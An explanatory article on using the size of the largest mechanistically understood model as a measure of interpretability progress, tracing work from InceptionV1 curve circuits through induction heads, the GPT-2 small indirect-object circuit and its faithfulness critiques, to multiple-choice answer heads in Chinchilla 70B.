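# The largest model with a mechanistically understood behavior as a measure of interpretability progress

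## What the yardstick counts: size, behavior and understanding

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by how its internal parts work. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose constants, called parameters, get their values from training, not from a programmer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that developers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compare the task to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

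The size yardstick informally measures interpretability progress by the size of the largest model in which someone has explained at least one behavior mechanistically. It appeals because the field's early work was on small models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) complained that existing analyses covered only small models far from the state of the art. One founding study examined two-layer networks, and a widely cited later one examined a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Lieberum and colleagues instead studied Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as that version of GPT-2.

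Critics doubted for several reasons that the methods would carry over to large models. Testing components one at a time takes more compute as their number grows. ACDC, a 2023 program that searches for circuits automatically, has to rerun the model for every connection it tests, so Rai and colleagues judge it unsuitable for large models. If large models do not contain the same internal structures as small ones, findings may also not transfer, and researchers will have to interpret every model and every task anew. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp.

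Explaining a behavior in a large model is some evidence against the objection that interpreting large models takes too many resources. It is little evidence against the objection that the explanations would be too long, since an explanation of one behavior can be short even if an explanation of the whole model could not be. Barez and colleagues still list the difficulty of scaling to frontier models, the most capable of their day, as one of the limits of current methods.

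### Transformers, circuits and activation patching

Almost every model in the record is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (a list of numbers, often thousands of them) for each token's position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. The attention heads come first and move information between positions: a head computes how much weight to give the current position and each earlier one, and adds a correspondingly weighted mix of their contents. Then the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, the neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each and projects the result back. If h(l) stands for the residual stream after layer l, and one leaves out a rescaling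 step,

h(l) = h(l−1) + Attn(h(l−1)) + MLP(h(l−1) + Attn(h(l−1))).

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more trained matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

Because every component only adds, the final vector is a sum, and a researcher can calculate how much any one head contributes to a given word's score. This is the head's direct effect. Its total effect may be larger or smaller, because later components take its output as part of their input.

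A circuit is a set of these components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular behavior. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) defines a circuit more strictly, as the smallest such set that is faithful to the model's behavior on a task. A task consists of inputs, expected outputs and a metric. A faithful set reproduces what the full model does, including its mistakes.

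The usual test of a circuit is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one of the model's internal values with the corresponding value from another prompt. In an example from Rai and colleagues, the model answers "Paris" to "The capital city of France is" and "Rome" to "The capital city of Italy is". The researcher runs both prompts and stores the output of every component. The researcher then runs the Italian prompt again, but overwrites the output of one attention head with its stored output from the French prompt and lets the later layers recompute. If the score for "Paris" rises, the head is sufficient, to some degree, to restore the French answer. To test whether the head is necessary, the researcher puts its Italian output into the French prompt and checks whether the score for "Paris" falls.

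Researchers often measure the gap between the two logits rather than the "Paris" logit alone, so that components that raise both logits equally don't affect the result. Suppose the gap, Paris minus Rome, is +4 on the French prompt and −4 on the Italian one, and patching one head into the Italian prompt moves it to −1. The head has recovered 3 of the 8 points, or 37.5 percent. Patching all the components of a proposed circuit at once gives the same kind of figure for the circuit.

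Because the two prompts differ only in the country, the experiment cannot identify the components that recognize a question about capitals. Some models also contain backup components that become active when another one fails, so removing a head the model normally relies on may have little effect. Overwriting a component with zeros can put the network into a state that never occurred in training, in which case a drop in performance is weak evidence about what the component does. Using a value from another real prompt reduces this risk.

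### Which size

Size most often means the total number of parameters. This number is unambiguous for a dense model, which uses all of its parameters on every token. But many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which replace an MLP with many smaller ones, the experts, and use a router to pick a few of them for each token. According to Barez and colleagues, a layer can have from 8 experts to 256 or more. If the router picks 8 out of 256, a token passes through about 3 percent of the layer's expert parameters, so the model's active size, the number of parameters it uses on each token, is far below its total size.

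Either the total or the active parameter count could reasonably be used as the model's size. The total is what a researcher has to store and search, while the active count is closer to the amount of computation behind any single answer. Neither count reflects another difficulty with these models, which is that patching a value in one layer can change the router's choices in later layers. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the value from the effect of the new routing.

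Size can also mean training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters, so doubling the text roughly doubles the compute without changing the parameter count. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do, and so in what there is to explain.

Developers of closed models, which keep their models' parameters private, generally publish none of these figures. Anthropic has given no official parameter count for Claude 3 Sonnet or Claude 3.5 Haiku, although its researchers did some of the field's most prominent work on these two models. Any number on a chart for them is an outsider's estimate, so the public cannot tell whether, or by how much, Claude 3 Sonnet extended the record beyond Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters. Both Claude models are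 known to have been commercial products, which is weaker evidence of size than a parameter count but may be closer to what critics of small-model research wanted.

The yardstick counts every parameter in the network, even when the analysis involves only a small share of them. In the Chinchilla study, for example, the core analysis concerned 45 of about 5,200 attention heads and MLPs.

### Which behavior

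A behavior can be as small as one answer to one prompt, such as a model completing a particular sentence with "Paris". Barez and colleagues call the search for an explanation of such an answer query-level circuit discovery. They distinguish it from capability circuit discovery, in which researchers define the behavior by a set of prompts, such as the same sentence with a hundred different countries. A capability circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that set, but it may still fail when the question is worded differently, asked in another language or placed in the middle of a long conversation.

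The broadest target is everything a model does, which nobody has explained for any large language model. Much of what people most want to understand, such as how a model constructs an argument or carries out a plan, is broader than a single task but narrower than the model's entire behavior. Most circuit methods explain the choice of a single token, and behaviors that span many tokens remain hard to isolate. The size yardstick requires only one explained behavior, however narrow, so a result on a single sentence template counts as much as a result on reasoning in general.

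### Five claims that go by the name of understanding

Understanding is the least precise of the three terms. Some of the claims below concern neurons or attention heads, and others concern features, which are directions in a model's internal activations that researchers take to stand for one concept each. Researchers turned to features because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

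| Claim | In the capital-city example | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Naming what a component responds to | "This feature is active on mentions of France." | The label predicts activity on new text and separates the feature from similar ones |
| Locating the components that matter | "These six heads produce the answer." | Patching shows that they are necessary and sufficient, more so than random sets of equal size |
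| Describing the algorithm they run | "The model identifies the country, then retrieves its capital." | Changing an intermediate value changes the answer in the way the algorithm implies |
| Tracing one prompt | "Here, features for France and for capitals jointly raised the score of Paris." | Interventions on the original model confirm the steps on that prompt |
| Predicting the model on new inputs | "The model will give the largest city where that is not the capital." | Predictions made in advance hold on inputs that played no part in the analysis |

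The five cannot be ranked on a single scale, because a trace can be far more detailed than a list of important heads and still hold for only one sentence. None of them depends on the size of the model, so a label for one feature in an enormous model and a predictive account of a small one are different kinds of achievement.

A name for a feature is the easiest form of understanding to obtain. Researchers, or another language model, look at the passages where the feature is most active and describe what they have in common. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) class this evidence as correlational in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, because a good label distinguishes active contexts from inactive ones without confirming that the feature has any causal role. They also note that automatic scores for such labels can be high even on random structure.

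Forcing a feature up and watching the output change is stronger evidence than a label that fits, but it can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of one popular method for finding features, gives a counterexample with three internal coordinates. The first differs between two inputs, so a label may fit it, but no later step uses it. The second is inactive on both inputs but could change the output, so a forcing experiment may pick it out. Only the third produces the difference in the model's actual output. A claim about mechanism has to be about what the unmodified model computes.

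Researchers test claims about location with patching and with ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Barez and colleagues ask for necessity, sufficiency and also specificity, meaning that disturbing the components should affect the behavior in question more than other behaviors. Joshi and colleagues argue that even a result that passes these tests shows only that a particular intervention changes behavior on the prompts tested, not whether the same behavior also arises elsewhere in the network.

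To describe a model's algorithm, researchers need to know what information its components carry. Lieberum and colleagues saw a weakness in earlier circuit work, which identified the relevant components and the routes between them but usually focused less on the information those routes carried. Suppose that patching a value from the Italian prompt into the French one turns "Paris" into "Rome". The value might encode the country Italy or already encode the answer Rome. Patching it into "The official language of France is" helps distinguish these possibilities, because a value that encodes the country should produce "Italian". *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues for matched tests of this general kind. Researchers can show that a head is important to the behavior, decode the relevant information from it and reverse the damage from removing it without having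 shown that it plays the role they assign to it.

Researchers often trace a model's processing of a single prompt through a substitute network that imitates parts of the original with more readable features. Two networks can produce the same output through different internal steps, so the trace may describe steps that the original never takes. Barez and colleagues treat this as an open problem. Interventions on the original model reduce the doubt for that prompt, but they do not show that the explanation holds for other prompts.

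Prediction on new inputs is the most demanding standard, and researchers can measure it fairly directly. Barez and colleagues propose comparing how accurately people predict a model's behavior with and without an explanation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that an internal variable found on a narrow set of inputs may exist only on those inputs, and that more powerful search tools make such overfitting easier. It also describes an encouraging result, in which researchers who had located causally relevant variables could better predict a model's behavior on variants of a task, roughly because the model succeeded when it had matched the new input to an algorithm it already had. Joshi and colleagues point to the opposite outcome, in which an ablation suppresses a behavior on the test prompts but the same circuit is brittle when the inputs change.

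## 2020 to 2022: from tiny models to a circuit in GPT-2 small

Early circuit research was mostly on networks that classify images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied one called InceptionV1, using its weights, the parameters that connect its neurons, to work out how it builds complicated visual patterns from simple ones. Their best-documented example is a family of neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. These neurons take their input mainly from cruder curve neurons in an earlier layer. When the connecting weights are laid out as a small picture, they form a curve. They are positive wherever an earlier neuron would detect a piece of the right curve, and negative for earlier neurons tuned to opposing orientations.

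Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. For example, when they optimized an image to excite one of the neurons, the image filled with curves. When they rotated a photograph that excited the neuron, its activity faded as the neuron for the next orientation became active. In a follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers set the weights of a network by hand on the same principles, and its neurons responded to curves of many radii and orientations approximately as InceptionV1's do. This is a demanding test of an explanation, because anything the explanation leaves out is likely to make the rebuilt network behave differently.

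Other parts of InceptionV1 were harder to interpret. One neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Another detects cars from windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads this information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons to spare. Superposition makes circuits much harder to trace, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships. The researchers wrote that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model."

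### Transformers with two layers and no MLPs

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) applied the same approach to drastically simplified language models. Their transformers had at most two layers and no MLPs, whereas GPT-3, a large language model of the time, had 96 layers of attention and MLPs. They left out MLPs partly because they had made much less progress in understanding them, which they called a major weakness of the work.

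The simplification made it possible to write a whole model as a sum of readable parts. Let W_E be the matrix that turns a token into a vector and W_U the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. A transformer with no layers at all is just the product W_U W_E. It sees only the current token, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer of attention, the model becomes

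T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A_h ⊗ (W_U W_OV,h W_E),

where the sum runs over the attention heads. A_h holds the weights that head h gives to each position, and W_OV,h determines what the head copies from a position once it has given weight to it. The symbol ⊗ indicates that the left-hand factor mixes information between positions (Id, the identity, does no mixing) while the right-hand factor acts on each position's vector separately.

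The product in brackets is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. It shows which next tokens become more likely when the head gives weight to a given earlier token. A second table of the same size governs which earlier tokens the head gives weight to. Elhage and colleagues concluded that a one-layer model amounts to statistics about neighboring tokens and about patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier A makes C more likely after B.

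With two layers, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A head in the first layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" now contains information about "cat". A head in the second layer compares a vector from the current position, called a query, with a vector from each earlier position, called a key. At the second "cat", the query matches the key at "sat" because that key contains information about "cat". The head then copies "sat" and raises its logit. Elhage and colleagues called this second head an induction head. It doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it can also continue a repeated string of random tokens.

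### Induction heads up to 13 billion parameters

The next question was whether the mechanism matters in models people would use. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar rather than identical text, account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined in-context learning as predicting tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start, and measured it by comparing a model's loss (its average prediction error) at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. They examined 34 models throughout training, including a series they called full-scale, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

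Models with MLPs were too complicated for the matrix analysis above, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by behavior. They counted a head as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attended to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raised that token's logit. These heads formed abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the loss advantage at the 500th token rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. One-layer models, which cannot form the two-step mechanism, showed neither change.

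Two interventions supported the claim that induction heads cause in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head's key mixed in some of the key from the previous token, which lets a single layer form induction heads instead of the usual two. One-layer models then went through the same abrupt improvement, and models with two or more layers went through it earlier. They also removed heads one at a time from small models and found that induction heads accounted for nearly all the in-context learning in those without MLPs. They had no such ablations for the full-scale models, but they showed that induction heads exist there and can do surprisingly abstract things. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model also matched words between English, French and German sentences, and another put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier examples of the correct category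 in a made-up classification task.

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

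Few interpretability papers are this explicit about how a claim weakens as the model grows. The evidence was weaker for the large models partly because they had only about 15 saved snapshots from training, compared with 200 for the small ones, so two changes appearing at the same time were weaker evidence of a connection. The large-model data also could not rule out that the abrupt change happens when a network first learns to combine layers, which would produce induction heads and many other mechanisms together. Larger models have more heads available for those other mechanisms.

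Later work extended the causal evidence to larger models, though only for a narrow task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports zeroing the output of every induction head while the models predicted synthetic token sequences. Models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so something else in it could perform part of the task. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

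The size of the largest understood model in early 2022 depends on the evidence required. The record was already 13 billion parameters if a recognizable mechanism and correlational evidence are enough, but only a few layers if the evidence must include interventions on the model in question. The best-known result of that year was a much more detailed analysis of a model far smaller than 13 billion parameters.

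### Finding the indirect object

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain one complete behavior in GPT-2 small, a working language model with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

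Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in first names from a list of 100 and places and objects from short lists of common words. They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The model gave the right name the higher logit on 99.3 percent of prompts.

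To find the responsible heads, they worked backward from the output with a new technique, path patching. Ordinary activation patching measures a head's total effect, while path patching follows one connection at a time, from a sending head to a chosen receiver, which can be the final output or the input of a later head. It takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the original prompt and store the output of every head.
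2. Do the same for a prompt with the same structure but three unrelated names, so that no name repeats.
3. Run the original prompt with every head frozen at its stored output, except the sender, which gets its output from the three-name prompt. Record what the receiver would now take in.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

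A large drop means that the connection carries information the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues first took the final output as the receiver and found three heads, in the tenth and eleventh layers, that strongly favored the right name. They then asked which heads influence those three, and so on back to the first layers. The search ended with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role on the example prompt |
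|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | At "went", store the information that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | At the second "John", give weight to the first and record its position |
| Induction Heads | 4 | At the second "John", give weight to "went" and record the position of the first "John" by this other route |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | At "to", collect this record and turn the Name Mover Heads away from "John" |
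| Name Mover Heads | 3 | At "to", give weight to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | At "to", lower the logit of the name they give weight to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Take over when the Name Mover Heads stop working |

The model detects the repeated name at the second "John", using two mechanisms in parallel. The S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, John) act at the end of the sentence. They change the query of the Name Mover Heads so that most of their attention falls on "Mary", rather than lowering John's logit directly. The Name Mover Heads then copy that name almost automatically. When Wang and colleagues simulated a Name Mover Head giving all its attention to a single name, the head's output put that name among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

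What exactly do the S-Inhibition Heads pass on? It could be the name "John", or it could be the place in the sentence where John first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs from altered prompts, for example with different names in the same positions or with the first two names swapped. The resulting logit differences fit the formula

logit difference ≈ 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok

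to within an average error of 7 percent of the normal value. S_pos is 1 when the position information is correct and −1 when it is reversed. S_tok does the same for the name, with 0 for an unrelated name. The model mostly relies on a pointer to the earlier "John" and less on the name itself. With both signals reversed, it prefers "John" about as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". This is real evidence about the algorithm, and not only about which heads matter.

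Wang and colleagues also left all of the MLPs unexplained. Removing any single MLP after the first layer made little difference, but removing all of them together turned the logit difference to −1.1, making "John" the more likely output. In this circuit, the Induction Heads supply position information instead of copying the next token, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how. They left out some further checks for lack of time.

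### Three tests of the circuit

A list of plausible heads could still omit something important or include heads that do nothing, so Wang and colleagues defined three tests. All three use knockouts, which replace a head's output with its average over three-name prompts built from the same template. Averaging removes the specific name the head was carrying but keeps whatever the prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next.

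Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's performance. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56. Knocking out all heads outside the circuit changed it by 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's performance.

This number can be high even when researchers have missed half of the mechanism. If a model had two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which could solve the task alone, finding one would give a perfect score. GPT-2 small has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because the backup heads took over. They suspected that dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, had made the model robust in this way, but they did not confirm it.

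The completeness test is meant to catch such omissions. Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model, then checked whether the two still behaved alike, meaning that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| stayed small. There are too many possible sets to try them all. The gap was small for random sets and for sets consisting of a whole class of heads. But a greedy search, which picked heads one at a time to make the gap as large as it could, found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. (This matches the faithfulness figure by coincidence.) The worst sets combined heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

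The minimality test checks whether each head in the circuit is needed. Because a backup head can hide another head's contribution, the test first removes other heads and then measures how much the tested head adds. For instance, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24 with all four S-Inhibition Heads removed, and restoring one of them raised it to 1.01. Each of the 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value in some such comparison, which is a low threshold.

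A simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the weaker members of two other classes, was about as faithful as the full circuit. Unlike the full circuit, it failed the completeness test on random sets and on whole classes, but both failed about equally badly on sets found by greedy search. Including the other 13 heads therefore accounted for more of the redundancy, but not all of it.

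Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating Mary's name as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 percent of the time, against 0.7 percent normally and 0.4 percent when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead. A successful prediction on new inputs is valuable evidence for a circuit, but Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit. On these prompts, the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis had not covered.

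### Later checks on the circuit

The 87 percent figure became a reference point for the field, but it depends heavily on how it is measured. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reran the test with small changes that were as reasonable as the original choices. Knocking out connections between heads instead of whole heads raised the scores substantially. Scores fell when the replacement values came from a single three-name prompt instead of an average over many. They also fell when the knockouts covered every position in the sentence, including those where the circuit's own heads are supposed to act. The circuit scored better on prompts that named John first.

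Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, but they tested it by knocking out whole heads. Miller and colleagues tested the connections at those positions, the variant that best matches the original claim, and got the most troubling result. The median score was well above 100 percent, meaning the isolated circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model does. This suggests that the circuit lacks parts that normally weaken that preference.

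The averaging method also affected the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80 percent. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 50 and 200 percent, which average to 125 percent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores with the second. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

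Miller and colleagues concluded that different knockout methods answer different questions about a model, not that circuits are an artifact of the measurement. They used tiny transformers that a program had compiled from known code, so the correct circuit was not in dispute. In one of these, a connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems irrelevant, but replacing it with zeros breaks the model, which makes it seem essential. Both results are correct. Similarly, in IOI, knockouts that average over three-name prompts find the parts that choose between names, while knockouts with zeros would also find the parts that determine that a name should come next. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the method is known, and seven earlier studies that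 Miller and colleagues compared had used seven different methods.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of GPT-2 small's errors and successes, reports 79.7 percent accuracy on IOI, far below Wang and colleagues' 99.3 percent. The two papers probably measured accuracy differently. Wang and colleagues only checked whether "Mary" outscored "John", so a prompt could count as a success even if the model's first choice was a third word. If that is the reason for the gap, the circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, but not why it sometimes prefers another word.

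The circuit's fame has also made it less useful for testing interpretability agents. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of the circuit by OpenAI's model GPT-5, including name movers, S-Inhibition Heads and the numbers of individual heads. GPT-5 wrongly attributed the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley, and wrongly described the S-Inhibition Heads as suppressing John's logit directly. But much of the description is right, so an AI system that appears to rediscover this circuit may only be repeating what it learned from the literature.

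### The record at the end of 2022

Wang and colleagues believed theirs was the most detailed attempt yet to explain a complete behavior in a language model. They studied one grammatical choice, on prompts from 15 templates, in a model with about 0.1 billion parameters. The largest language models then had hundreds of billions, more than a thousand times as many. Wang and colleagues named scaling as a future challenge and briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family. A small number of heads also drove its output directly, but some of them did not attend to either name.

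## 2023: multiple-choice answering in Chinchilla 70B

In July 2023, eight months after the GPT-2 small circuit, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how well the same methods work on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it answers the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 examples on topics from high school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt contained a question and four options labeled (A) to (D), and ended with "Answer: (" so that the next token should be a letter.

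To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is correct and find the letter that belongs to it. Lieberum and colleagues studied only how Chinchilla 70B finds the letter.

### A skill that only the largest model had

The researchers chose this skill because smaller models in the Chinchilla family lacked it. The table shows five-shot accuracy, meaning that the prompt begins with five solved examples. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

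| Model size | Scored by letter | Scored by text of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model beat chance when scored on the text of the answers, so it had some of the relevant knowledge, but it couldn't use that knowledge to pick the correct letter. Lieberum and colleagues confirmed this with questions that require no knowledge, such as which of four listed options is "concent". Only the largest model did better than chance. The smaller models' loss matched that of guessing evenly among the four letters, so they had learned to answer with A, B, C or D but not to pick the correct one.

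Lieberum and colleagues wrote in a footnote that the skill probably appears only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard for a network to learn. If so, the skill's absence from smaller models is a weaker reason to study large ones than it seems.

Results from later models support the footnote. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) gave several models four-option questions whose answers were in the prompt, as part of *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. GPT-2 small scored 6 percent, but Qwen-2.5, with only half a billion parameters, scored 100 percent. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested training snapshots of the open model Olmo 7B in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* to see when it learned the format. Its accuracy on similar questions rose from near chance to near 100 percent between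 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, with no change in model size. Lieberum and colleagues needed the 70-billion-parameter model because it was the only Chinchilla model with the skill, but the skill does not require a large network.

### From 5,200 components to 45

Patching thousands of components one at a time is expensive in a model this large, so Lieberum and colleagues started with direct effects. Suppose a component adds the vector f(p) to the residual stream at the final position of prompt p. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by its root mean square (RMS), which is the rescaling step left out of the equations earlier. With the RMS held fixed, the component's direct contribution to the logits is

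Δ = W_U f(p) / RMS.

One run of the model therefore gives every component's contribution. For each component, Lieberum and colleagues took the contribution to the correct letter and subtracted the average contribution to A, B, C and D. If A is correct and a head adds 3 to its logit and 1 to each of the others, the average is 1.5 and the net effect on A is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. This measure leaves out components that raise all four letters equally, though such components may be what restricts the model's answers to letters.

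They averaged the net effects over 128 prompts from six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well. Forty-five components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80 percent of the summed positive effect. (The total excludes components that consistently count against the correct letter.)

Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and one MLP, which makes 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs. The 45 components are 0.9 percent of these 5,200, and include 0.6 percent of the heads and 16 percent of the MLPs. The overall figure understates the mechanism's size because it counts a whole MLP, with all its neurons, as one component. It also covers only components that affect the output directly, whereas the GPT-2 small circuit, which included 18 percent of that model's heads, ran from the first layers to the output.

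Lieberum and colleagues then tested the 45 components by patching activations between prompts with different correct letters. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's loss and accuracy. This is good evidence that information about the answer passes through these components, but weaker evidence that they are the whole mechanism. Lieberum and colleagues point out that this kind of patching finds a cross-section of a circuit. If all the relevant information passes through some set of late components, patching that set restores the answer no matter how much computation happened earlier.

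When Lieberum and colleagues patched the components one at a time, the total effects only loosely followed the direct effects. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which they could not satisfactorily explain. On prompts where B was correct, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect. They suspected that backup behavior, like that of the backup heads in GPT-2 small, was partly responsible. Because of these problems, they did not use total effects to remove false positives from their list.

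### The correct letter heads

The 32 heads fall into four loose groups according to where they attend from the final position. "Correct letter" heads attend to the label of the right answer. "Single letter" heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, in most cases regardless of which answer is right. "Uniform" heads spread their attention over all four labels, and "amplification" heads attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen an existing signal. Most of the 13 MLPs are also specialized. They strongly boost one or two letters when those are correct, but help little with the others or even hurt them. Some of the model's general skill at multiple choice therefore comes from components that don't individually follow a general rule.

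Lieberum and colleagues concentrated on the correct letter heads, which include the head with the largest direct effect of all. Their proposed mechanism has three steps:

1. Heads they call content gatherers attend from the final position to the last token of the correct option's text, and copy information about it to the final position.
2. Each correct letter head uses this information to form its query, which matches the key at the correct label.
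3. The head copies the letter from that label and raises its logit. MLPs, mostly after layer 15, have already added the letter's identity to the residual stream at the label.

Path patching supported the link between the first two steps. The most important content gatherer, in layer 24, has a small direct effect but a large total effect, as expected of a head that works through other heads. Lieberum and colleagues left some of the other links as hypotheses.

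The attention patterns are also evidence against a simpler mechanism, in which the model copies each label forward to its option's text and then attends to the correct text, much as an induction head would. The heads instead attend to the labels themselves. Each label comes before its text, so the vector at that position cannot contain information about the option that follows. But it can contain information about earlier options, so a head attending to the label D could in principle receive the information that A, B and C were all wrong.

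To find out what the queries and keys represent, Lieberum and colleagues collected them from 1,024 prompts and split each into its average, marked μ, and the remainder, marked δ. The attention score, which is the dot product of a query and a key, then has four terms:

q·k = q_μ·k_μ + q_δ·k_μ + q_μ·k_δ + q_δ·k_δ.

The first two terms are the same for all four labels, so they cannot favor one label over another. The third contained little information about which label is correct, so most of that information must be in the fourth. Lieberum and colleagues then used singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Three of the 128 directions captured about 65 to 80 percent of the variance in the queries and keys, and 80 to 90 percent of the variance in the values, the vectors that a head uses to make the copy.

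Patching in attention computed from these three directions worked as well as patching in the full attention. In this three-dimensional space, the keys for A, B, C and D form tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. Four points can be equally far apart only in three or more dimensions, so a model that treats the four options evenly could hardly use fewer. The queries form looser clusters, perhaps because the model is sometimes unsure of the answer.

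### Tests with changed labels

A natural interpretation is that each key represents "Nth item in a list" and that the query selects the correct N. Lieberum and colleagues tested this interpretation by changing the prompts and checking whether the three-dimensional version of the attention still worked.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Periods or semicolons instead of line breaks, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
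| Random capitals such as O, E, B, P as labels | The compressed attention recovers a third to a half of the loss |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 as labels | Chinchilla does the task badly, and the correct letter heads seem to contribute nothing |

Random letters worked as labels, but less well than A to D, which suggests that the heads do not respond only to an item's place in the list or only to the identity of the letters. Queries and keys for changed labels pointed in roughly the usual directions but were closer to the average, which weakens the match between them. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the heads use a partly general feature for position in a list together with something specific to the letters A to D. The result for numbers is harder to interpret, because there was little successful behavior to explain.

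They also tried to write what the correct letter heads do as a short program. It gets an item number for each label, finds the label whose number matches the correct item, and raises the logit of that label's letter. They say the program's names are accurate only to a first approximation. How the heads would treat mixed labels such as 1, 2, C, D probably depends on the exact lengths and directions of the vectors, which are hard to express in code.

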